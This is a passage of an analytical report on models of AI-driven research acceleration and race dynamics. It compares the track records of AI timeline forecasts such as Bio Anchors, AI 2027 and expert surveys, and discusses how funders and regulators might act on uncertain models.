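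It would still be hard to tell from early data which of the two kinds of growth was under way. Suppose we measure A on a scale where today's value is 13, so that A log A now rises as steeply with A as the power law in the 17-month calculation (p = 1.39). If the first doubling takes 4.5 months in both cases, the power law makes progress ten times as fast after 17 months and infinite after 19. With A log A, the tenfold speedup takes about 43 months, and progress never becomes infinite. A government would have more than two extra years before the tenfold speedup, although both equations start with the same speed and slope.

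### The time it takes to build the next AI

A more important change is to allow for the time each round of improvement takes. Researchers have to design, train and test an AI before it can help build the next one, and Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. The standard equation leaves it out, so every improvement in A immediately speeds up further improvement.

Ord proves that growth in separate rounds reaches a singularity only if two conditions hold. The durations of the rounds must add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period, and the improvements must add up to infinity. If no round can be shorter than some minimum, such as a week, the first condition fails and there is no singularity, however large each improvement is.

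The first condition can matter more than the size of the improvements. Suppose round n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. The improvements are enormous, but the times 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … add up to infinity, so there is no singularity. If round n instead takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A, there is a singularity, because the times add up to a finite number while A still grows without limit.

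In one of Ord's examples, which he credits to Solomonoff, AI researchers make computers twice as fast in two years. They then run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. The series ends in a singularity after four years. But if no round can take less than three months, there is no singularity. Computers are 32 times as fast after four years as at the start, and from then on their speed grows exponentially, rising 16-fold each year.

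*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result by changing other assumptions. When improvements arrive at random times instead of continuously, the threshold stays the same. An explosion is still certain if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1 and impossible otherwise, and only its date becomes uncertain. But any fixed delay between creating an improvement and using it removes the singularity.

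With such a delay and an r above 1, the number of digits in A eventually grows by a factor of r during each delay. For r = 1.39 and a six-month delay, the number of digits would double about every 13 months. So r = 1 is still the threshold for acceleration, but A no longer becomes infinite in a finite time. Chan and colleagues' argument depends only on the acceleration, but their 17-month timetable is less secure because it leaves out the delays.

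### When researchers can't replace chips

Neither random timing nor delays change the basic loop, in which better AI supplies more research. A shortage of chips can break it. Whitfill and Wu represent research effort as a combination of computing power, K, and research labour, L:

F = [γK^s + (1 − γ)L^s]^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ is the importance of computing power and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for missing chips, perhaps by designing better experiments. If σ is below 1, they can do so only to a limited extent, because the experiments still need chips to run. At σ = 1 the formula becomes F = K^γ L^(1−γ).

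The table shows what happens with γ = 0.5 when the number of researchers rises 100-fold and computing power stays the same. The last column gives the condition for an explosion after full automation. As before, β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find.

| σ | Rise in research effort | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30-fold | r above 1 |
| 1 | 10-fold | (1 − γ)r above 1, so r above 2 here |
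| 0.5 | 1.98-fold | β below 0 |

In the last row, research effort could at most double, even with infinitely many researchers. Once effort is near that limit, progress can keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu think this is implausible, because human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI. So if computing power and labour substitute poorly for each other, progress would fade even if AI took over all the research.

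To estimate σ, they compared computing power per employee with wages relative to the price of computing at four AI companies. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The baseline version treats this as companies substituting computing power for labor. The frontier-experiments version replaces computing power with the number of experiments a company can run at the scale of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, and in this version the same data suggest that companies need researchers and experiments together.

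| Data or method | σ, baseline | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All data, 2014–24 | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing costs | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate the effect of pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

An elasticity can't be negative in this model, so the estimates in the right-hand column are best read as zero or slightly more. Whitfill and Wu describe the results within each version as similar. But recalculating the cost of computing moves the baseline estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, from above the threshold of 1 to below it. The margins of error around 0.89 and around the estimate for 2020 onwards both include 1.

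An elasticity just below 1 would also leave a lot of room for acceleration. With σ = 0.89 and γ = 0.5, a million times as many researchers would raise research effort about 71-fold, and no number of researchers could raise it more than about 273-fold. Growth must eventually slow, but perhaps not before it has caused the problems that Chan and colleagues worry about. The frontier-experiments estimates allow far less acceleration, because when the elasticity is near zero, extra researchers are almost useless without extra experiments.

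The data don't show which of the two versions is right. They cover 27 combinations of company and year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that this could make the second version badly wrong. However, if the baseline version were right, adding the size of the largest models to the calculation shouldn't have changed the estimate of σ, but the estimate changed completely.

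*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) drops the assumption that AI does all the research. In its model, some tasks always require people, but their share shrinks as AI improves. An explosion requires AI to take over tasks quickly enough and to become efficient enough to run on fixed computing power. Tadepalli estimates a separate rate of return for each requirement, and both rates have to be above 1. The estimate for taking over tasks is 3.45 (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22), while the estimate for efficiency is only 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52).

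When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, an explosion occurred in 49 per cent of cases. It never occurred in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency gains, but it occurred in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Full automation is therefore not necessary for an explosion in this model, and it is not sufficient in Whitfill and Wu's. But Tadepalli leaves out computing power for experiments, so the 49 per cent doesn't account for the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied.

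### Which conclusions hold and which reverse

The first four conclusions below hold in most of the models that address them. The other five reverse under plausible changes.

| Conclusion | Support | Exceptions and reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Greater hostility makes a race more dangerous | The 2013 model; Stafford and colleagues | None among these models, but most don't vary hostility |
| More rivals make a race more dangerous | Most cases of the 2013 model; Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues; Gan | The 2013 model when skill matters much more than recklessness and each team knows only its own capability |
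| A shared limit on speed reduces risk | Fudenberg and Koh; Gan | Danger that comes only from time spent using AI, at a constant rate |
| Fully automated research accelerates if r is above 1 | The standard growth equation; Li and colleagues, even with random timing or delays | Researchers who can't easily replace chips |
| Knowing rivals' capabilities makes a race more dangerous | Most cases of the 2013 model; highly decisive races in Emery-Xu and colleagues | Less decisive races; firms that can see and answer a rival's speed-up |
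| One company's restraint achieves little | Gan | The middle range in Fudenberg and Koh, if the rival also paces |
| More resources per firm make AGI more dangerous | One side of the critical number of firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | The other side of that number |
| Growth that is faster than exponential becomes infinite | The standard growth equation | A log A; any minimum generation time |
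| Full automation causes an explosion | The baseline version in Whitfill and Wu, if r is above 1 | Their frontier-experiments version, unless ideas get easier to find |

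## How forecasts from models, trends and experts have compared

Comparing forecasts with what happened is a harder test than a robustness check, which only compares models with other models. Experts have made many forecasts of benchmark scores whose outcomes are now known. The best-known models forecast milestones that are still in the future, so their track record is mainly on their inputs and on what they implied for past years.

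### The biological anchors model

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, forecast when AI would become transformative, meaning powerful enough to make the world economy grow about ten times as fast. In her biological anchors model, she projected the growth of effective compute and guessed how much of it training such an AI would require. She based these guesses on biological comparisons, ranging from the computing done by a human brain to that done by every animal brain in evolutionary history. Her median date was in the early 2050s.

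Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, compares Cotra's inputs with later measurements by Epoch AI. She expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but the actual rate was 10.7-fold. Her estimates of spending and the price of computing were close. Her large error was in algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30 per cent a year when it was actually about 200 per cent.

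In the model, effective compute has to grow by roughly 12 orders of magnitude. If it grows by a factor of g each year, this takes 12/log₁₀(g) years.

| Assumptions | Growth per year | Years to grow a trillionfold |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 3.6-fold | 21.6 |
| Cotra's, with algorithmic progress of 68% a year | 4.7-fold | 18.0 |
| Cotra's, with algorithmic progress of 200% a year | 8.3-fold | 13.1 |
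| Epoch AI's measurements | 10.7-fold | 11.7 |

The 68 per cent in the second row comes from the study Cotra mainly relied on, in which the computing power needed to match an early image classifier had halved every 16 months. She lowered the figure because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at transformative AI. She also wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends". She started with a trend from an unrepresentative task and adjusted it in the wrong direction, and the model compounded both errors over decades.

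People disagree about what this implies about the method. Astral Codex Ten finds it impressive that correcting two inputs almost repairs the forecast. Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of the model gives 2030 for AGI instead of 2043 when it uses Epoch AI's numbers. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the hard part was estimating the compute needed for AGI, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. Nobody can settle that until AGI arrives. The corrected date of 2030 matches what many forecasters now believe, but they could be wrong, and a date in the 2040s is still possible for Cotra's more demanding milestone.

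The model's overconfidence is easier to show. It gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now favour. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research had warned of this overconfidence, because the model used single values instead of ranges for inputs such as algorithmic progress.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

Critics found serious flaws in the simulation published with *AI 2027* in April 2025, and its dates have since moved both earlier and later. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains that Kokotajlo's median had moved beyond 2027 by publication, but everyone on the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years. A somewhat later arrival would therefore not refute the scenario.

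The AI Futures Project's forecast for full automation of coding moved three to five years later with its December 2025 model, largely because the model predicted a smaller research speedup from AI before that point. At the time, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032.

About three months later, both moved roughly a year and a half earlier, to mid-2028 and mid-2030. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the reasons. New models had kept to the fast trend in METR's time horizons, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That second change removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3), which at four months each brings the date forward by about six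 months. About a third of the revision therefore came from his impression of a single model.

Forecasters can adjust a model this sensitive to fit almost any change of opinion. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing a single parameter, which sets how quickly doublings of the time horizon get easier, could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

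In 2025, the simulation's median date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, while Lifland's own median was 2030 because he allowed for unknown mistakes. In August 2026 he wrote that 2030 looked more right. This slightly favours judgement over models, but no superhuman coder existed at that point, so he was comparing two old forecasts with a newer one.

The newer forecast was soon out of date. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80 per cent of the recent acceleration to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert these figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which matches 2^0.8. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent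 chance of a speed-up that large by November.

These forecasters all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows AI down. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this a 50 per cent chance before 2029. This milestone is more advanced than a superhuman coder, which the 2025 simulation had forecast for December 2028. If the new forecast is right, the simulation's date was too late, and Lifland's adjustment made the error larger.

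Lifland and colleagues made one of their new estimates by keeping the old model and discarding every run that didn't match the 1.7-fold speed-up. The remaining runs have a median of February 2027. But this estimate still relies on the equations that had given the observed speed-up such a low probability. They looked for what had gone wrong and reached no firm conclusion. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

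Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to a further step in the November forecast, its 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. METR's report concerns the automation of AI research. People who expect a long wait usually argue that progress will stall once AI research is automated, because data from other fields is hard to collect. The report contains no evidence for or against that argument.

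### When forecasters grade themselves

The same group also grades the *AI 2027* scenario against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. They raised the estimate to about 75 per cent in July, and to between 70 and 90 per cent by August.

At 65 per cent of the story's pace, an event set 20 months after publication would happen after about 31 months. In the story, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, so at the slower pace the same events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. This estimate assumes that the pace so far will continue through a period unlike any before it.

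The grade depends on how the graders average the predictions and which ones they count. In February, grouping the predictions by category gave 58 to 66 per cent, while the median of the individual predictions was 84 per cent. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65 per cent mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction, while the speed-up from AI was at only 17 per cent of the predicted level. Lifland and colleagues explain that this shortfall is partly due to their later lowering their estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began.

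Revenue is a better test, because outsiders can check it. The story predicted that the largest AI company would have annual revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, and *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) puts Anthropic's at around $65 billion that month. Other predictions failed. The story had China bringing its AI projects together under state control by mid-2026, but the graders see no sign of this. It also predicted that the public would pay more attention to AI than it does.

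Self-grading can therefore show whether forecasters made checkable claims and whether those claims came true, and it is most convincing when they report their own misses. It can't yet show whether the growth equations are right, because the story before 2027 describes fast but fairly steady progress, which a forecaster could also have predicted by extending a trend.

### The three-parameter uplift model

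The coding-uplift model that Lifland and colleagues published in August 2026 is simple enough to work by hand. If uplift is u today and U for an Automated Coder, and the excess over 1 doubles every d months, the wait is

t = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)) months

Kokotajlo's inputs of u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5 require 4.25 doublings, which take about 21 months and end in May 2028. Only the doubling time varies in the table.

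| Doubling time | Wait | Date, counting from mid-August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 8.5 months | May 2027 |
| 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 5 months | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 7 months | 30 months | February 2029 |
| 10 months | 42 months | March 2030 |

Every extra month of doubling time adds more than four months to the wait. The target matters less, since raising it from 20 to 32, the full AI Futures Model's value in the median case, adds only three and a half months.

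The top three rows reflect real disagreements about the data. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The excess over 1 grew 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. This doubling time is the model's most influential number, and it is based on the staff's opinions. Lifland and colleagues lengthened it to about 3.5 months because one of Anthropic's models, Mythos Preview, was ahead of the company's long-run trend. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly in deference to other researchers who thought the doubling time was longer.

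The simple model makes predictions that someone could check before 2028. From Kokotajlo's starting point, uplift should be 3 in January 2027, 5 in June and 9 in November. But people would first have to agree on how to measure uplift, and so far they don't.

### What researchers and superforecasters expected

Dates from surveys of AI researchers vary widely with the year and the wording of the question. In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 researchers when unaided machines would outperform humans at every task. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. When the question was about automating every occupation, the 50 per cent date was 2116, about 70 years later, although the two questions should have similar answers.

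Forecasts over shorter periods are easier to score. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 included 169 experts and superforecasters, and 38 of its 172 questions have resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities each group had given to what AI later did. MATH tests competition mathematics, MMLU has exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

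| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt found the same pattern in an earlier experiment from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), his predictions and those of the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated. Machine learning researchers improved by the second year, but superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

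More recent forecasts have made the same mistake.

| Who forecast, and when | Question | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | When AI will solve an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Expert panel, November–December 2025 | Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
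| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | Longest time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

The mathematics forecast was wrong by more than 25 years, though Todd, who reports it, had given only a 7 per cent chance of such a result by the end of 2027. The same expert panel had been less pessimistic, giving a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a white paper published in November. A success within a year doesn't refute that figure, but it suggests the panel expected a longer wait.

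The programming result is weaker evidence than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent on a programming test. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems at the time, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had already solved three between them.

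Forecasters have underestimated AI on tests with clear right answers, but Todd notes that most of them correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. A panel that underestimates AI's results on those tests could therefore still be right about the economy. Forecasters also don't underestimate technology in general. The tournament's participants were too optimistic about green technology. For 2024, the median expert expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, but they removed 0.01 million.

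In the tournament, accurate short-term forecasters did not share a view of the long term that a government could adopt. Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about catastrophic risk by 2100. Todd finds that AI company leaders, who have an obvious interest in sounding optimistic, were only slightly too optimistic over the past 18 months. A reader who assumed that what they promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have forecast well.

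### The time-horizon trend to late 2026

Forecasts of METR's time horizons have come from models, trends and experts, so the three can be compared directly. In August 2025, Greenblatt calculated that their doubling time had shortened from the long-run seven months (about 210 days) to 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025 (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*).

The four curves in the next table all start in March 2025 from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80 per cent success, roughly where the *AI 2027* simulation began. People were discussing all four at the time.

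| Curve | May 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months, as in 2019–25 | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| Doubling every 4.5 months | 2.2 hours | 6.3 hours |
| First doubling takes 4.5 months, each later one 10% less time | 2.9 hours | 15.6 hours |
| Doubling every 3.5 months, as in 2024–25 | 4 hours | 16 hours |

METR measured Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours in May 2026. The long-run trend was far too slow, and the accelerating curve from *AI 2027* came closest. But one measurement can't show which of the three faster curves is most accurate. Less than three weeks earlier, the record was 1.5 hours, which implies a doubling time of about five months since March 2025. The new record implies just under four. METR also revised its set of tasks in the meantime, so the start and end of the series aren't strictly comparable.

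The figure for the end of 2026 will make it easier to tell which curve fits best. Todd forecast 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9, and in October thought this was on track. A result in that range would fit a steady doubling every four to five months. The accelerating curve, which looked best in May, would then have been too high by at least six hours.

The experts' forecast looks much like the old trend. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. Doubling every seven months from there gives 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which is exactly the experts' median, while doubling every four months gives 6.4 hours. Todd says his forecasts from early 2025 were too slow for a similar reason. He couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the two trends.

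In this case, forecasters who extrapolated recent data beat those who used the whole series, but that isn't a general rule. Early in 2025, Greenblatt found reasonable arguments for even faster progress, which might have taken the horizon at 50 per cent success to eight hours by August. The actual horizon that August was far shorter.

The 2022 tournament also compared people with a mechanical rule that continued the current trend. Individual experts and superforecasters did not beat it. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than the individual forecasts, but it showed no clear advantage over the rule. The tournament's organisers warn that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't occur. A rule that predicted no change also beat the individual forecasters, but it would have been useless for forecasting AI benchmarks.

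### Game theorists and real conflicts

The race models don't make dated forecasts, so none of these records tests them. The closest evidence comes from a study of whether game theorists can predict what people in a conflict will do. In *Forecasting Decisions in Conflict Situations*, Kesten Green (2002) gave people disguised descriptions of six real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, and asked them to choose what happened from a short list of decisions. Some relied on unaided judgement. Others role-played the conflict, and Green counted the decision they reached as their forecast.

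| Method | Participants | Forecasts | Correct, averaged over the six conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgement | 290 | 207 | 28% |
| Game theorists | 21 | 99 | 37% |
| Role-playing | 933 | 158 | 64% |

Unaided judgement was about as good as guessing. The game theorists' nine-point advantage over it is uncertain, because the margin of error on the difference would be about 11 points even if every forecast were independent. The forecasts were not independent, since 21 people made all 99 of them about the same six conflicts. In a 2005 follow-up with eight conflicts, Green found that game theorists did about as well as people using unaided judgement, while role-playing was still right roughly twice as often.

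Commentators in the same journal disputed whether the comparison was fair. The role-players were mostly students and the game theorists were specialists working alone, so the methods differed in who used them as well as in how they worked. Green also tested game theorists rather than game theory itself, since they did not have to build and solve a model. They had a short description and no data on what each side wanted, and a game theorist who could have measured the payoffs might have done better.

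That defence doesn't help the race models much, because nobody has measured the payoffs of AI companies either. The role-players also had the advantage of being able to respond to one another as the conflict developed. In the race models, changing the assumption about whether developers can do this reverses the conclusion about transparency. Six conflicts are a small sample, though, and none of them was a race to build a dangerous technology.

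## When a weak model should still change a decision

People have to choose careers and budgets before anyone knows whether the models are right, so a poor forecasting record doesn't settle whether to act on a model. In the June 2025 critique of the *AI 2027* simulation, titotal objected most strongly to people "basing life decisions" on "shoddy toy models". titotal wanted a model to have either a strong conceptual justification or a good fit with existing data before people relied on it. Failing that, people should look for plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty about AI, and avoid actions that would backfire if the forecast were badly wrong.

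### The exchange over flawed models

Someone who works on AI governance replied the same month, accepting the technical criticisms but not the advice. A person who ignores *AI 2027* and stays in the same job also relies on a model, perhaps the rule of thumb that staying put is usually wise. Failing to prepare may also do more harm than preparing unnecessarily. Someone who prepares for AGI that doesn't arrive might lose some savings or start a family later, while a society that fails to prepare might face mass unemployment or new weapons.

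The reply also expressed doubt that AI governance has a middle plan that works well across timelines. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might try to work with the current administration, while someone who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade gaining expertise. A compromise between these plans could work poorly in either case.

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (December 2025) uses the example of going to law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over a career. Anyone deciding whether to go has to assume something about AGI, even if they refuse to name a probability. The project's forecasters think intuition combined with a model is a better guide than intuition alone.

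The best reply on titotal's side is that a model can be worse than none if it makes a guess look like a research finding. Politicians in Europe used a 2010 economics paper on government debt to argue for austerity before other researchers found a spreadsheet error in it. A critic can also point out that a toy model is weak without having a better one, and could consider many possible curves while giving the published one very little weight.

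It also isn't obvious which mistake is worse. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord warns that people worried about AI risk may lose influence if years pass without the changes they predicted. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor roughly estimate that preventing an AI takeover would be worth 30 to 50 per cent more if AI research were fully automated by 2035 than by 2027, mainly because extreme concentration of power is less likely on the slower schedule. Work aimed at the 2027 scenario would therefore have to reduce the risk of takeover by 1.3 to 1.5 times as much to be equally valuable, before allowing for how likely each scenario is. They think researchers who can start immediately may manage this, but funders probably can't.

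The strongest reply to titotal's advice is that "extreme uncertainty" isn't enough to choose a plan. The AI Futures Project points out that it could mean AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next 1,000 years, which gives only a 0.3 per cent chance in the next three. It could also mean taking AI companies' much earlier dates somewhat seriously. The project agrees that plans should be robust, but thinks a robust plan includes being ready for AGI soon.

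Such plans can be hard to find. On AXRP, Eli Lifland recalled that the *AI 2027* team tried to write an ending that went well even if alignment took longer to solve than a slowdown of two or three months would allow. They struggled to write one that seemed realistic. This is only weak evidence, since others might think of plans the team missed.

### Where the threshold lies

In an invented example, a funder has to choose between two programmes. Programme F returns 10 units of benefit per dollar if AI research is automated within three years, and 1 if it isn't. Programme S returns 4 either way. If P is the probability of automation within three years, F returns 10P + (1 − P), or 1 + 9P, on average, which is more than S returns when P is above one-third.

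Suppose a toy model gives a probability of 60 per cent and the other evidence suggests 20 per cent. If the funder gives the model a weight of w, the combined probability is P = 0.6w + 0.2(1 − w), which reaches the threshold of one-third when w is one-third. The funder doesn't have to think the model is more likely than not to be adequate. The weight needed depends on how far the other evidence is from the threshold.

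| Probability from other evidence | Weight needed to switch to F |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.52 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 20% | 0.33 |
| 30% | 0.11 |
| 35% | None, because F is already better |

In the bottom row, this model can't change the choice. A model that gave 30 per cent also couldn't change the choice of someone who started at 20 per cent, because every weighted average of the two is below the threshold. So before arguing about how good a model is, people can check whether any weight they might give it would change what they do.

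Errors in a model also matter most near the threshold. The forecasters corrected faults that titotal and another critic had found, and made a few smaller changes. In the simpler version of their simulation, this moved the median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55 to about 30 per cent. The AI Futures Project considers such revisions normal and stresses that a substantial chance remained. But if F's return had depended on that milestone, a funder who followed the model entirely would have chosen F before the corrections and S afterwards.

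Some decision rules don't require probabilities, and climate economists use these rules when they can't agree on what the probabilities are. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes two. The max-min rule picks the option with the best worst case, which here is S, because it never returns less than 4. The min-max regret rule picks the option with the smallest maximum shortfall from the best choice in hindsight. That is F, which could fall short by up to 3 units, compared with 6 for S. Both rules aim for robustness, but here they pick different options, and both still depend on estimates of the returns.

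### Dividing the budget

So far, each extra dollar has achieved as much as the last, so the funder should put everything into whichever programme is better on average. In practice, the best opportunities run out. Suppose instead that the total benefit from each programme grows with the square root of its funding, scaled so that giving either programme the whole budget achieves the same as before. With a = 1 + 9P, the best share for F is then

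a²/(a² + 16)

The table uses the case where the other evidence suggests 20 per cent.

| Weight (w) | P | Best share for F, constant returns | Best share for F, diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 24% | 0% | 38% |
| 0.3 | 32% | 0% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 100% | 57% |
| 1 | 60% | 100% | 72% |

With diminishing returns, even a weight of 0.1 raises F's share from 33 to 38 per cent, but this increases the expected benefit by less than 0.2 per cent. Diminishing returns also make mistakes about w less harmful. If the right weight is 0.5 and the funder uses 0.3, the loss is less than half a per cent, compared with 13 per cent under constant returns.

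One person can't easily pursue a fast career and a slow one at once, but a funder or a whole field can support people who do each, which weakens the argument that AI governance has no middle plan. Ord recommends thinking about the whole portfolio this way. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, suggests that people at leading AI companies concentrate on very early dates and school students on later ones, even if they all agree on the probabilities. Splitting the money still fails when a project needs a minimum amount to work.

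### Measuring before committing

The funder might also be able to buy better evidence. Suppose again that returns are constant, and that the other evidence suggests only a 5 per cent chance of fast automation, so that switching to F now requires giving the model a weight of more than 0.52. A study costs 2 per cent of the budget and predicts either fast or slow automation. It has an 80 per cent chance of being correct, whichever is coming. But waiting for the study means starting F late, which lowers its return under fast automation from 10 to 8.

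With a weight of 0.3, P is 21.5 per cent. The study has about a 33 per cent chance of predicting fast automation, and that prediction would raise P to about 52 per cent. A late start on F would then return about 4.7 units per dollar, compared with 4 from S, so the funder would choose F. Otherwise the funder would choose S. After paying for the study, the average return is about 4.1, slightly better than choosing S without it.

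| Weight (w) | P | F now | S now | Study first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5% | 1.9 | 4 | 3.9 | S now |
| 0.3 | 21.5% | 2.9 | 4 | 4.1 | Study first |
| 0.6 | 38% | 4.4 | 4 | 4.7 | Study first |
| 0.8 | 49% | 5.4 | 4 | 5.2 | F now |

The study is the best choice when w, the weight given to the model, is between about 0.24 and 0.71. In that range, the model justifies doing the study but not choosing F without it. At a weight of 0.6, for example, F would be better than S if those were the only options, but doing the study first is better than either.

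In the top row, the study would waste money because no result would change the decision. Even a prediction of fast automation would raise P only to 32 per cent. More data can also leave a forecaster less certain. When a reader asked whether a year of new data would narrow the forecast for an Automated Coder, the AI Futures Project replied that on average it should. But if the new data pointed to later dates, the forecast might spread over more years. A funder who waits a year might therefore have no better basis for choosing.

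A weak model can still help people choose what to measure. The forecasters say one reason to simulate many possible paths is to see what each implies for time horizons or coding uplift before AGI arrives. A metric that looks much the same on the fast and slow paths isn't worth funding, even if it is interesting.

### Steps that are hard to undo

Instead of funding a study, the funder could pilot F. Suppose the pilot uses a tenth of the budget, provides the same information as the study, and lets the funder expand F without delay. With a weight of 0.3, the money in the pilot returns only 2.9 units per dollar on average. But the funder can choose how to spend the rest of the budget after seeing the result, so that money returns about 4.6 units per dollar, and the overall average is 4.4. The pilot is therefore worth running, even though F is a bad choice for the whole budget.

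This works only if the funder can still change course. *Metis AI* (2026) traces the general point to the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who showed in 1974 that keeping an option open has value when a decision is irreversible and new information may arrive. A calculation that compares only F and S today leaves that value out.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) applies this idea to regulation. In its model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and a firm can increase its scale but never reduce it. The firm learns about the technology by scaling it up and by waiting. It may know more than the regulator, and it may care less about harm to society or gain an unusually large amount from success.

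In this model, an adaptive speed limit provably gives society the best guaranteed result across all the kinds of firm considered. The limit caps how far the firm can scale up in each period, and the regulator revises it as information arrives. The firm may still go slower, and society also benefits if it does so because it has learned something worrying or wants to keep its options open. When the technology has finitely many possible levels, this limit is also the only policy with the best guarantee that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon later.

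The result supports temporary, adjustable limits over permanent ones, but a weak model could still strongly affect where the regulator sets the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo derive the cap from the regulator's beliefs about how likely the technology is to be harmful and how much harm it would do. They also study a single firm, so the calculation leaves out the risk that a rival goes ahead while the regulated firm waits.

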